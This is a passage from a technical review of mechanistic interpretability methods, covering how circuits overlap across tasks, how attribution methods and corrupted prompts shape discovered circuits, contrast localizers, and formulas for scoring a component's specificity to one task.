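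Adding neurons together therefore hides variation between examples as well as between tasks. A researcher who moves from blocks to neurons to find task-specific parts should expect to find parts specific to particular examples too. The filter at P per cent will remove most of those, but the remaining parts may not fully account for the task, as the name-completion result suggests.

The trade-off between consistency and specificity may be avoidable. Latents are more consistent than neurons and no less specific, though mainly on one task. Li and Subramani speculated that features might provide both properties, and on addition they come fairly close. It seems plausible that addition uses much the same features for any pair of numbers, while name completion needs different features for different names. If so, part of the inconsistency comes from the task, and no choice of unit would remove it.

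Averaging causes the same problem for relative scores. If researchers average scores over all of a task's examples before comparing tasks, a feature that is decisive for 5 per cent of them will look weak, however specific it is to that task.

### How much depends on the attribution method

The circuit also depends on the attribution method, and changing the method alters the list of components more than changing the task does. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks overlap by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56.

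The methods disagree partly because EAP-IG favours MLP blocks in the Gemma models much more than RelP does. But they also disagree in the Llama models, where their circuits overlap by 0.15 to 0.45. Their scores for individual components agree only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.42 in the Gemma models and 0.39 to 0.61 in the Llama models (identical rankings would give 1). The two methods' neuron circuits overlap by more than 0.3 only on addition.

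Li and Subramani's broad conclusion holds despite this disagreement, because under both methods circuits of heads and blocks are consistent and unspecific, while neuron circuits are inconsistent and specific. Claims about particular components are less certain. Average overlap between tasks is about 0.38 under RelP, well below the EAP-IG figure, so a component that is shared under one method may not be shared under the other. The 17 shared components in Llama-3.2-3B were identified using only EAP-IG.

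### Reuse as a property of the model

Low overlap does not prove that a model handles two tasks differently. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three models that accept images and text. They prepared visual and textual versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they built the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. The circuits consisted of attention heads and single neurons at particular token positions.

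On average, the two versions of a task shared only 18 per cent of their components. After a correction that sets the overlap of random circuits to zero, the overlap was close to zero at the positions that held the picture or the list. It was 12 per cent at the question, even though the words there were the same, and 38 per cent at the final position. Yet when Nikankin and colleagues exchanged the parts of the circuits that process the question, or the parts that produce the answer, the model performed about as well as before, so different components can evidently do the same job. The parts that process the picture or the list were not interchangeable.

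Tasks that use unrelated features of the same block will also count as sharing that block, because overlap counts shared components without measuring what they compute. To find out whether the tasks share an operation, researchers have to intervene on the shared components and see whether they behave similarly across tasks.

The best example is an experiment on the coloured objects task, where GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the heads that suppress the repeated name in name completion were also active here, but suppressed all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in name completion, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The copying heads in later layers also changed their attention as expected from the name-completion circuit. These results would be unlikely if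 the overlap were accidental.

Mondorf and colleagues obtained a similar result by combining circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but the two together performed it correctly 78 per cent of the time. However, combining circuits often lowered accuracy on other tasks. For example, adding the reversing circuit lowered the repeating circuit's accuracy on plain copying from 90 to 80 per cent.

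Merullo and colleagues regard reuse as helpful for interpretability. If a model used separate components for every task, the full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. A modest number of general operations, each used in many tasks, would be much easier to understand. Li and Subramani value the shared core for a similar reason, but their results don't yet show that it consists of such operations. The layer-15 retrieval head is a good candidate, but most of the core is made of blocks that may hold many unrelated features.

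The distinction matters less for anyone who wants to change a model. Some editing methods correct a single fact by rewriting a particular weight matrix. If many tasks depend on that matrix, the edit may disturb them whether or not they use it for the same purpose. Li and Subramani think their findings apply less directly to methods that adjust activations along a chosen direction, since these can leave the rest of a component's output unchanged.

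## Contrasting inputs within a single task

Circuits for different tasks overlap heavily even though attribution patching already includes two controls. The method compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one, and it usually measures the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Both controls remove components that don't help the model choose between the two answers, but they keep components that help it choose between answers on every task.

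### What cancels in a prompt pair

The two name-completion prompts are identical until the second "John", which becomes "Mary" in the corrupted prompt. Every component therefore scores zero at the earlier positions, and a component that behaves the same on both prompts also scores zero at the later ones. Nanda points out that such a pair, by design, reveals nothing about how the model recognises the task or works out that a name should come next.

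The table shows four invented components and what each adds to the logits of "Mary" and "John".

| Component | Clean prompt (Mary, John) | Corrupted prompt (Mary, John) | Change in Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes any name likelier | +2, +2 | +2, +2 | 0 |
| Favours "John" as the commoner name | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0 |
| Makes any name likelier, but more so on the clean prompt | +3, +3 | +1, +1 | 0 |
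| Copies the name that should come next | +2, 0 | 0, +2 | 4 |

The contributions in the top two rows cancel because the output is the same on both prompts. In the third row the output changes, but it moves both logits equally, so the logit difference stays the same. Nanda found that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 in favour of "John", a third of the total logit difference. This bias receives no score, but it shifts the logit difference on both prompts. Nanda removes it by also running each pair with the roles of the two prompts exchanged.

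Only the copying component remains after the contrast, and it may well copy answers on every task. The layer-15 head in Llama-3.2-3B is probably an example, since it attends to names, digits or truth values depending on the problem. The pair of inputs can't distinguish this head from one that copies only names.

The choice of wrong answer determines what else cancels. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses ten tasks, and the wrong answer is often the one that would be right for the corrupted prompt. For "France, whose capital," the corrupted prompt names Italy, so the paper subtracts the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris". The effect of a component that makes all capital cities more likely would therefore cancel. If the paper had measured only the probability of "Paris", that component could have received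 a score.

### How the corrupted prompt shapes the circuit

The more a corrupted prompt differs from the clean one, the more components can receive a nonzero score. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle's version of name completion replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Bob". No name then occurs twice in the corrupted prompt, so a component that only detects repetition responds differently to the two prompts and can score. Its effect would cancel in the pair above, where both prompts repeat a name. Nanda suggests going further and using arbitrary web text as the corrupted prompt, which could reveal the components that recognise the task.

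At the other extreme, the prompts can be too similar. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, can generate corrupted prompts. It separates corruptions that change the answer, such as swapping a name, from those that preserve it, such as paraphrasing. The toolkit warns against using pairs with the same answer to find a circuit, because attribution patching then has no difference to explain.

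Different corruptions can also remove different information. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B learns a task from examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words and their capitalised forms. When the corruption disrupted the rule but kept the outputs capitalised, the model's wrong answers were still capitalised words. When it also disrupted the kind of output, the model produced other tokens. Using only one of these corruptions would give an incomplete picture of what the examples contribute.

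How much the circuit changes seems to depend on how much the corruptions differ. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, examined a model trained on protein sequences. It had to fill in a missing amino acid in a segment that occurs twice, and they corrupted the other copy in four ways:

- replacing each amino acid with a similar one
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
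- shuffling them
- masking them

Similar replacements produced the smallest circuits, and the other corruptions' circuits largely contained them. Of the neurons found with similar replacements, 83 per cent also appeared when the researchers shuffled the segment. The choice of corruption therefore changed the number of extra components more than it changed the core. A similar replacement preserves most of the segment's chemistry, so components that respond to the chemistry probably cancel. But all four corruptions destroy the match between the two copies.

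In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tried much less similar controls. Their method links features in successive layers of Gemma 2 2B if they are active together and point in similar directions, without using attribution patching. It then subtracts how often each link occurs in a set of contrast prompts from how often it occurs in the target prompts. The researchers kept the target prompts fixed, changed the contrast prompts, and measured how much the selected links overlapped with the original selection. The targets were toxic text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user expresses).

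| Contrast prompts | Overlap for toxicity | Overlap for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same source | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0 |
| Target and contrast prompts both redrawn | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The bottom row shows that some of the change is sampling noise, but using general web text as the contrast altered the toxicity links far more than redrawing the data did. Adjusting the model along the selected features still reduced toxicity by 0.12, compared with 0.17 originally, so quite different links can serve much the same purpose. For sycophancy, the method failed completely with ordinary text. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, and without that format in the contrast prompts, the method couldn't separate agreeing with the user from answering a multiple-choice question.

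The wording of the clean prompt also affects which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement examples written in several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A component that looks specific to the task may therefore be specific to a template.

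In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without using corrupted prompts. They write five paraphrases of each of 100 task examples and average each example's gradients over its paraphrases, so that effects of wording tend to cancel. They then look for directions that the gradients of different examples share, and rank components by their contribution to those directions. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the known 26-head circuit. The method still uses the difference between a right and a wrong answer, but because it doesn't contrast inputs, components that do the same thing on every prompt can again receive nonzero scores.

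### Contrasting high- and low-scoring examples

Researchers can also contrast two groups of examples, rather than two versions of a prompt. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* to find out what makes some examples more useful for training than others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 11,679 multiple-choice science questions and gave each question three scores. AUM measures how clearly the model preferred the right answer during training, EL2N measures how large its error was early in training, and GradAlign measures whether training on the question would also help with the validation questions.

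For each score, they took the top and bottom 15 per cent of the questions, 1,751 in each group, and ran EAP-IG on each group separately. They corrupted each question by adding random noise to its token representations, and measured the log-probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong one. For each group, they kept the 250 highest-scoring of the 84,715 connections, which gave six circuits in total.

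Lee and colleagues compared contrastive with one-sided discovery by scoring every question in three ways: how strongly it activated the high-group circuit, how strongly it activated the low-group circuit, and the first score minus the second. They then fine-tuned the model on the top 30 per cent of questions under each criterion. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Questions selected by | AUM | EL2N | GradAlign |
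|---|---|---|---|
| High-group circuit | 85.8 | 86.7 | 86.6 |
| Low-group circuit | 84.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| High minus low | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| Random choice | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.8 |

The contrastive score does better for AUM and GradAlign but worse than either circuit alone for EL2N, although Lee and colleagues write that it consistently does better. The differences are at most 1.5 points. In the paper's other fine-tuning experiments on these questions, accuracy across repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 2 points, though mostly below 1, so the advantage may be noise. The comparison also tests whether a score selects good training data, which is not the same as testing whether a circuit is specific.

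The overlap between the six circuits is a further reason to doubt that they are distinct. Pairs of circuits overlap by 0.28 to 0.55, while two random sets of 250 connections would overlap by about 0.0015. Lee and colleagues report only that every pair overlaps by less than 0.56, and treat this as evidence that the circuits are distinct. The high and low circuits for the same score overlap by 0.36 to 0.38, which means that they share 131 to 137 of their 250 connections. All six circuits share a backbone in the earliest and latest layers and differ mainly in the middle.

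Ablating the high-group and low-group circuits also had similar effects. Removing the high-group circuit for AUM lowered the average AUM score by 7.0, and removing the low-group circuit lowered it by 7.3, compared with 1.2 for random connections. For EL2N, the two drops were nearly identical.

Lee and colleagues argue that contrasting the groups suppresses components that all inputs need. But they ranked the connections for each group separately, so a connection that both groups need could appear in both lists. The noise probably made this more likely, because it disturbs the whole input, including the instructions and the answer format. To remove the shared connections, they needed to compare the two groups' scores for each connection before choosing the top 250.

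### Functional localizers

Neuroscientists have long used a similar contrast to find specialised brain regions. In a functional localizer, they record activity under a condition that should engage the function of interest and under a matched control that should not, then select the regions that respond more to the first condition. The language network, for instance, responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

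AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this localizer to language models. They presented 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their units were the individual entries of the residual stream after each layer, of which LLaMA-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. They ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated uncertainty:

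t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences/240 + variance for non-words/240)

The means and variances are those of the activation's absolute value. If a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a variance of 0.24 on both, then t = 0.2/√0.002, or about 4.5. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units with the highest t, up to 1 per cent of all units.

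Unlike attribution patching, this procedure uses no gradient. It finds units that respond differently to the two conditions, whether or not the model's output depends on them, so ablation is needed to show that they matter. In ten models, setting the top 0.125 per cent of units to zero lowered performance on three language benchmarks (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations), while ablating the same number of random units had little effect (0.1). Five models could still complete "The quick brown fox" sensibly when a random 1 per cent of their units were removed, but produced gibberish when the language units were removed instead.

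These units seem necessary, but it is much less clear that they are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input and so fails at any task posed in words. Under a relative score, the "language network" would count as a set of shared components. Non-words are such a broad control that the contrast may select whatever the model needs to process ordinary text.

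Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle doubt even the ablation result. A few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer selected such outliers, setting them to zero would do great damage whatever their function. But large activations alone wouldn't give a unit a high t, because multiplying all its activations by 20 multiplies the numerator and denominator of t equally. An outlier would also have to respond reliably more to sentences. The objection to zero ablation still holds, and comparing outliers with random units whose activations are of ordinary size would not answer it.

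Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for a language network using circuits instead and didn't find a unified one. Across five models, circuits for tasks about linguistic form, such as verb agreement, had a median overlap of 0.15 with one another and 0.11 with circuits for tasks that need reasoning or knowledge. But the form circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed the reasoning or knowledge tasks, so they may share a mechanism that overlap doesn't capture.

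### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two narrower localizers. One contrasted hard with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning. The other looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map, which also misrepresents the world but involves nobody's beliefs. Only three of ten models showed specialised units for reasoning, and only four showed them for theory of mind.

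A larger test by some of the same researchers was more discouraging. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ablated the top, bottom or a random 1 per cent of units in 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than both controls on any of six benchmarks, and on a mathematics benchmark, ablating the bottom units did significantly more harm than ablating the top ones.

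Jamaa and colleagues also swapped the localizers. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer reduced performance more than ablating those from the theory-of-mind localizer. This may be because harder sums engage components that many tasks share. Neither localizer could have revealed this sharing on its own, because each compared two conditions of the same kind, arithmetic in one and stories in the other.

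The selection rule may be part of the problem. Taking the top 1 per cent always returns a set of units, even if none of them responds to the contrast. With only ten stories per condition, chance alone would give about 1 per cent of units (some 1,300 in LLaMA-3-8B) a t-value above 2.5. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) keeps only units whose difference between conditions is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so its localizers can return few units or none.

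A more closely matched control narrows what the contrast can pick up, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected units are specific to one grammatical phenomenon. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical counterparts, which removes much of what separates sentences from non-words. It ran this contrast separately for each phenomenon and again took the top 1 per cent of units. Different kinds of agreement recruited the same units, which became apparent only from comparing the results of several localizers.

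## Formulas for scoring a component relative to other tasks

Li and Subramani proposed relative scores but didn't give a formula. Several are possible, and the choice can change which component ranks as most specific to a task. Most come from related research, such as work on machine unlearning (removing one ability from a trained model while keeping the rest) and on neurons that respond mainly to one language.

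An invented example shows how the formulas differ. Four components have the scores below on a target task and two comparison tasks. All the scores are positive and, for now, on the same scale.

| Component | Target | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

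Ranking by absolute score puts A first, although A matters just as much to the other tasks. B matters more to the target than to the others, but it contributes to all three. C has a smaller effect, almost exclusively on the target, and D contributes almost nothing to any task.

### What each rule rewards

Let s be a component's score on the target task, m its mean score on the comparison tasks, and d the standard deviation of its comparison scores. Five rules give each component a number:

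- difference: s − m
- ratio: s / m
- standardised difference: (s − m) / d
- difference in rank: mean rank on the comparison tasks − rank on the target task
- entropy: −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each task's share of the component's total score

| Component | Difference | Ratio | Standardised difference | Difference in rank | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| B | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 0 | 1.46 |
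| C | 2.85 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.019 | 20 | undefined | 0 | 0.53 |

The difference ranks components by their extra attribution, so B comes first. It also favours large components, because a small relative increase in an MLP block's score can exceed an attention head's entire score.

The ratio measures how exclusive a component is to the task, regardless of the size of its scores, so C ties with the negligible D. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) used a ratio to choose which neurons to remove from a model to make it lose one ability. The numerator is a neuron's average absolute activation on the data to forget, and the denominator is its average on the data to retain plus a small constant ε. The constant prevents division by zero and also lowers the ratio most for components with tiny scores. With ε = 0.01, C scores 18.8 and D only 1.8, which puts D below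 B.

*CASS* (2026), a method for merging several fine-tuned models into one, scores an attention head by taking its contribution to the target task, subtracting its mean contribution over all tasks, including the target, and dividing the difference by that mean plus ε. Without ε, C and D tie again at 1.73, because for a fixed number of tasks the score depends only on the ratio of the target contribution to the mean over the other tasks.

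A standardised difference is large when the target score lies far outside the usual range of the comparison scores. It cannot be calculated for D, because D's two comparison scores are identical and their standard deviation is zero. Two comparison tasks are also too few to estimate a spread. A researcher could instead divide by the variation between examples, as the t-statistic for the language network does, but the result would measure how certain the difference is and give little indication of how unusual the target task is.

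The difference in rank is zero for all four components, because every task ranks them A, B, C, D. Ranks would vary more across tasks in a model with hundreds of components, but a rise from 150th to 100th place would count as much as a rise from 51st to first.

Entropy is low when one task accounts for most of a component's total. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced this rule for neurons, using the probability that a neuron is active in each language instead of an attribution score, and selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. Entropy doesn't identify which task a component serves. A component with scores of 0.2, 3 and 0.1 has the same entropy as C but serves the first comparison task. The rule can also select neurons that several languages share, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, because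 a neuron that is active in two languages out of many also has low entropy.

Set difference selects components but does not score them. It keeps a component that is in the top q per cent on the target task but not in the top p per cent on any comparison task. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to individual weights, using the same percentage for mathematics and for other text. In the example, taking the top half on every task leaves nothing, because A and B are the top two each time. Taking the top three on the target task and excluding the top two on the comparison tasks leaves C.

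### A minimum importance

The tie between C and D disappears if the researcher first discards components that hardly matter to the target. A minimum target score of 1, which is a tenth of the highest, removes D, and the ratio then ranks C first, B second and A third.

Entropy scores also need a safeguard against rarely active neurons, because a neuron that fires on only a few tokens, all in one language, has an entropy of zero. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore requires a neuron's highest activation probability to reach the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities across neurons and languages.

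The threshold applies to the absolute score, so a relative score can supplement absolute attribution but not replace it. The choice of threshold is also arbitrary. A minimum of 5 would exclude C as well and leave B as the most specific component. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) describes another drawback of a hard cut-off for model weights, which is that a weight just over the threshold is treated the same as one vastly more important to the data being forgotten. Its method instead shrinks each selected weight in proportion to its relative importance, rather than deleting it.

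B and C are different kinds of component, so no threshold can determine which is the better answer. B is more useful for learning what the model does more of on the target task, and C is a better starting point for disabling that task with few side effects. Reporting the difference and the ratio together would let readers see both components.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A raw attribution score is in units of the task's output metric, usually a logit difference. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6 logits on the target task and by 2 on a comparison task, scores on the target task will tend to be three times as large, and nearly every component will look specific to it. The number of examples can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues sum each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples, which doesn't change the ranking within one task but would inflate the scores of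 the task with more examples when comparing tasks.

One remedy is to divide each score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, as in activation patching. This works poorly if the model can barely do one of the tasks, because the gap is then close to zero and the scores become huge.

Another option is to divide each component's score by the total score of all components on the task, but this can change the result. In the example, A's share of the total is 0.48 on the target task and averages 0.73 on the comparison tasks. A now seems to matter less to the target than to the other tasks, although its raw scores are the same on average, only because B and C take up more of the target's total. The difference in shares also puts C (0.131) slightly ahead of B (0.125), reversing their order.

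Rank difference and set difference avoid the problem because they use only the order of components within each task. The ratio partly avoids it. Multiplying all comparison scores by the same factor doesn't change the order of the ratios, but if only one of several comparison tasks has inflated scores, that task dominates the mean.

### Absolute values before or after subtraction

Components that work against the right answer have negative scores, so researchers have to decide whether to take absolute values before or after they compare tasks. The table shows three invented components.

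| Component | Target | Comparison mean | Absolute values, then subtract | Subtract only | Subtract, then absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the target, harms the others | 4 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Helps the others much more | 1 | 9 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Harms the target only | −6 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 |

Taking the absolute value last is a mistake for most purposes. It makes the middle component tie for first place in specificity to the target, even though that component matters nine times as much to the other tasks as to the target.

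Taking absolute values before subtracting measures whether a component affects the target more than other tasks, regardless of direction. This finds the component that harms only the target but misses the one whose effect changes sign between tasks. Subtracting signed scores finds the second but misses the first. Researchers looking for components that support the target more than other tasks should therefore subtract signed scores and keep the positive results. They should take absolute values first if they want the components whose removal would disturb the target most. *CASS* measures the size of each head's output, which can't be negative, and keeps only heads with positive selectivity.

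Signed scores don't work for ratios and entropies. If a component scores 2.1 on one comparison task and −2 on another, its mean comparison score is 0.05. A score of 1 on the target task then gives a ratio of 20, even though the component has a larger effect on both comparison tasks. Scores can also cancel when averaged over examples. A component that scores 3 on half the examples and −3 on the rest will look irrelevant unless the researcher takes the absolute value of each example's score before averaging.

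### Removing directions that tasks share

A researcher can also treat all the scores for one task as a single vector, and remove the part of it that points in the same direction as the scores for other tasks. If t is the vector of target scores and u the vector of comparison means, the rule is:

remainder = t − (t · u / u · u) u

In the example, the factor in brackets is 1.14, and the remainders are −1.4 for A, 4.0 for B, 2.8 for C and 0.02 for D. The remainders are close to the plain differences, but the factor adjusts to the scale of the comparison scores, so multiplying those scores by ten would not change the remainders. With many comparison tasks, the researcher can find several common directions and remove them all.

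So far, most applications of this idea remove directions from activations or weights, not from attribution scores. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations for each of 23 emotions. It found the main directions of variation in activations from 250 emotionally neutral stories, enough to explain half of the variance, and removed them from each emotion's direction. On new stories, the right emotion then had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 by chance. The directions evidently work, but a comparison with chance doesn't show how much the removal contributed.

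*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested the removal itself in Moshi, a speech model. It computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for recordings of that emotion. Adding this direction to the model's activations should make the generated voice express the emotion. But the directions for anger, happiness and surprise were so similar that the voice often expressed the wrong emotion. The experiment removed half or all of the direction the emotions shared. The table gives the probability that an automatic classifier assigned to the intended emotion.

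| Intended emotion | Nothing removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happiness | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Sadness | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |

Removing half of the shared direction made anger the most likely emotion in speech meant to sound angry, where happiness had previously scored higher. Removing all of it almost eliminated the anger. The shared direction apparently helps make angry speech sound angry, so treating it as background was wrong. Sadness hardly changed, as expected, because its direction had little in common with the others. The experiment covers one model and used no human listeners, but it clearly shows that complete removal can destroy what a researcher wants to isolate.

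Deciding what counts as shared also requires a threshold. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) splits the weight changes from fine-tuning into shared and unique parts. It relaxes its criterion for what is shared because the changes for similar datasets rarely align perfectly.

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite approach, searching for the smallest set of directions at a layer that preserves a model's performance on a logic task when all other activity at that layer is removed. Ablating these directions in the middle layers reduced performance on the logic task to near chance but largely spared the control tasks, which covered language, working memory, factual knowledge and arithmetic.

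### Choosing the comparison tasks

Each rule finds what distinguishes the target task from the particular tasks it is compared with. Suppose the target is addition and component C performs the arithmetic. If the comparison task is subtraction, C might score 3 on addition and 2.9 on subtraction. Its ratio would be about 1, so the researcher would discard the mechanism of interest. If the comparison task is name completion, C would have a high ratio, but so would any component that reads digits or helps produce number tokens. These components reflect the format of the task, or the whole family of numerical tasks, and would score just as highly on subtraction.

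In an extreme case, the circuits for the two parts of the ARC science exam overlap so heavily that using one part as the comparison for the other would cancel almost all of the score. Han and colleagues found more overlap within domains than between them even for single neurons, so scoring smaller units doesn't remove the problem.

When Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons according to their ratio, with general text as the data to retain, they could reduce the largest OPT model's accuracy on computer code by about 35 per cent while reducing it by 5 per cent on the general text. Python and code in general, which are more closely related, were harder to separate. One would expect this if the model uses many of the same neurons for different programming languages, but the broader code collection also includes Python files, which may account for some of the difference.

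Averaging over several comparison tasks can hide that a component matters as much to one of them as to the target. For example, a component that scores 10 on the target, 10 on one comparison task and 0 on another has a target-to-mean ratio of 2. Subtracting the highest comparison score from the target score gives zero, which is the stricter and more informative result. The mean also depends on how many tasks of each kind the researcher includes. Adding a third science quiz would make quiz components look more shared, even though the model has not changed.

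A sensible design would use comparison tasks that vary in their similarity to the target task and report each result separately. For addition, these could be subtraction, a task with digits but no arithmetic (such as copying a number), and a task with no digits. A component that scores higher on addition than on all three is a good candidate for being specific to addition. One that scores higher on addition only when compared with the task without digits probably handles numbers in general.

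### Does a shared component do the same work in every task?

Subtracting a component's score on other tasks makes most sense if the component does the same work in all of them. Its score on the other tasks then measures that shared work, and the difference measures what it does specifically for the target task. Cognitive subtraction in brain imaging relies on an equivalent assumption, which neuroscientists have long debated. Researchers scan people during two tasks that supposedly differ by one mental process, subtract one image from the other, and attribute the remaining activity to that process. The assumption, called "pure insertion", is that adding a process leaves all the others unchanged.

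*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston et al., 1996) argued that this assumption doesn't hold for the brain and that researchers should test it with a factorial design, which covers every combination of the processes. The paper's experiment combined recognising an object with retrieving its name. Name retrieval alone didn't activate the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, but it strongly changed that region's response during recognition.

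In an invented example, the region's activity is 10 with neither process, 10 with retrieval alone, 14 with recognition alone and 20 with both. Retrieval adds nothing by itself but adds 6 during recognition. The interaction is (20 − 14) − (10 − 10) = 6, and a study that compared only two of the four conditions couldn't detect it. A Case Western Reserve University news item describes a later study that also found the assumption behind cognitive subtraction to be wrong.

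Language models show interactions of this kind in their answers. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked OLMo-3-7B for the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. The interaction between format and fact explained 23 per cent of the variance in the log-probability of the right answer in the final model, and this interaction had grown during training. If format and fact were independent, the log-probability would be the sum of one term for each.

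The same design would work for attribution scores. A researcher could score a head on addition and name completion, each as an open question and as multiple choice. If the head scores 5 on multiple-choice addition and 1 in the other three conditions, the interaction is (5 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 4. The head is then specific to the combination of addition and multiple choice, rather than to either one alone.

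Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested whether shared components change what they do across tasks. Each prompt states which of three links exist between three named points. For the same links, one instruction asks whether a two-step path exists and another asks whether a direct link does. They slightly shifted one attention head's output and measured how a later head responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the instruction more than doubled the response for one pair of heads (from 0.0107 to 0.0238) and reversed the sign of the response for another.

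They then used two simpler instructions, to read fact 1 or to read fact 2. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they edited an early activation so that the model read fact 2 although the prompt still asked for fact 1. The answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two instructions called for different answers. Two heads selected in advance also switched, with the share of their response that depended on fact 2 rising by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma and by 69 and 92 in Qwen.

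A relative score could completely miss a change in what a component does. If a head contributes 2 logits to the answer under each of two instructions, the difference is zero, even if the head carries a different fact each time. A score near zero therefore means that a component matters about equally to two tasks, but it may do different things in them.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The two heads each contributed little, since restoring either one to its original output reversed at most 1.6 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence between components changed more across tasks than the pattern of their importance to the answer, but this result depends on including one point in the residual stream that accounts for nearly all the importance. Among the heads alone, the pattern of importance changed more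 in two of four models.

In a sense, the heads also do the same work in every task, since they respond to whichever fact the task calls for. A researcher who describes them that way can reasonably count them as shared and subtract them, but the remaining circuit for "read fact 2" might then leave out the heads that carry fact 2.

### Training a mask to spare other tasks

All the formulas above score components one at a time. Another approach is to search for a set of parts whose joint removal harms the target task and leaves other behaviour intact. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, did this for small sets of related facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant. They trained a mask, which is an on-off switch for every weight in the upper half of the model's layers, and left the weights themselves unchanged.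 Training minimised a weighted sum of four losses:

- Suppression compares the remaining model's predictions for the target facts with a uniform distribution over all tokens, so it is lowest when the model has no idea of the answer.
- Knowledge maintenance compares the remaining model's predictions for other facts with the original model's.
- Language maintenance makes the same comparison on ordinary text from Wikipedia.
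- Sparsity penalises the share of weights that the mask removes.

The first three use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The maintenance losses serve the same purpose as comparison tasks, but from the start they influence which parts the method selects.

The table gives results for GPT-2 small, averaged over seven sets of facts. The last three columns show the increase in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the right token a lower probability. The original model's perplexity was 162 on the target facts, 73 on other facts and 38 on ordinary text.

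| Parts removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, trained mask | 1.4% | 590.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weights, random | 1.4% | 24.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Neurons, trained mask | 4.7% | 715.9 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
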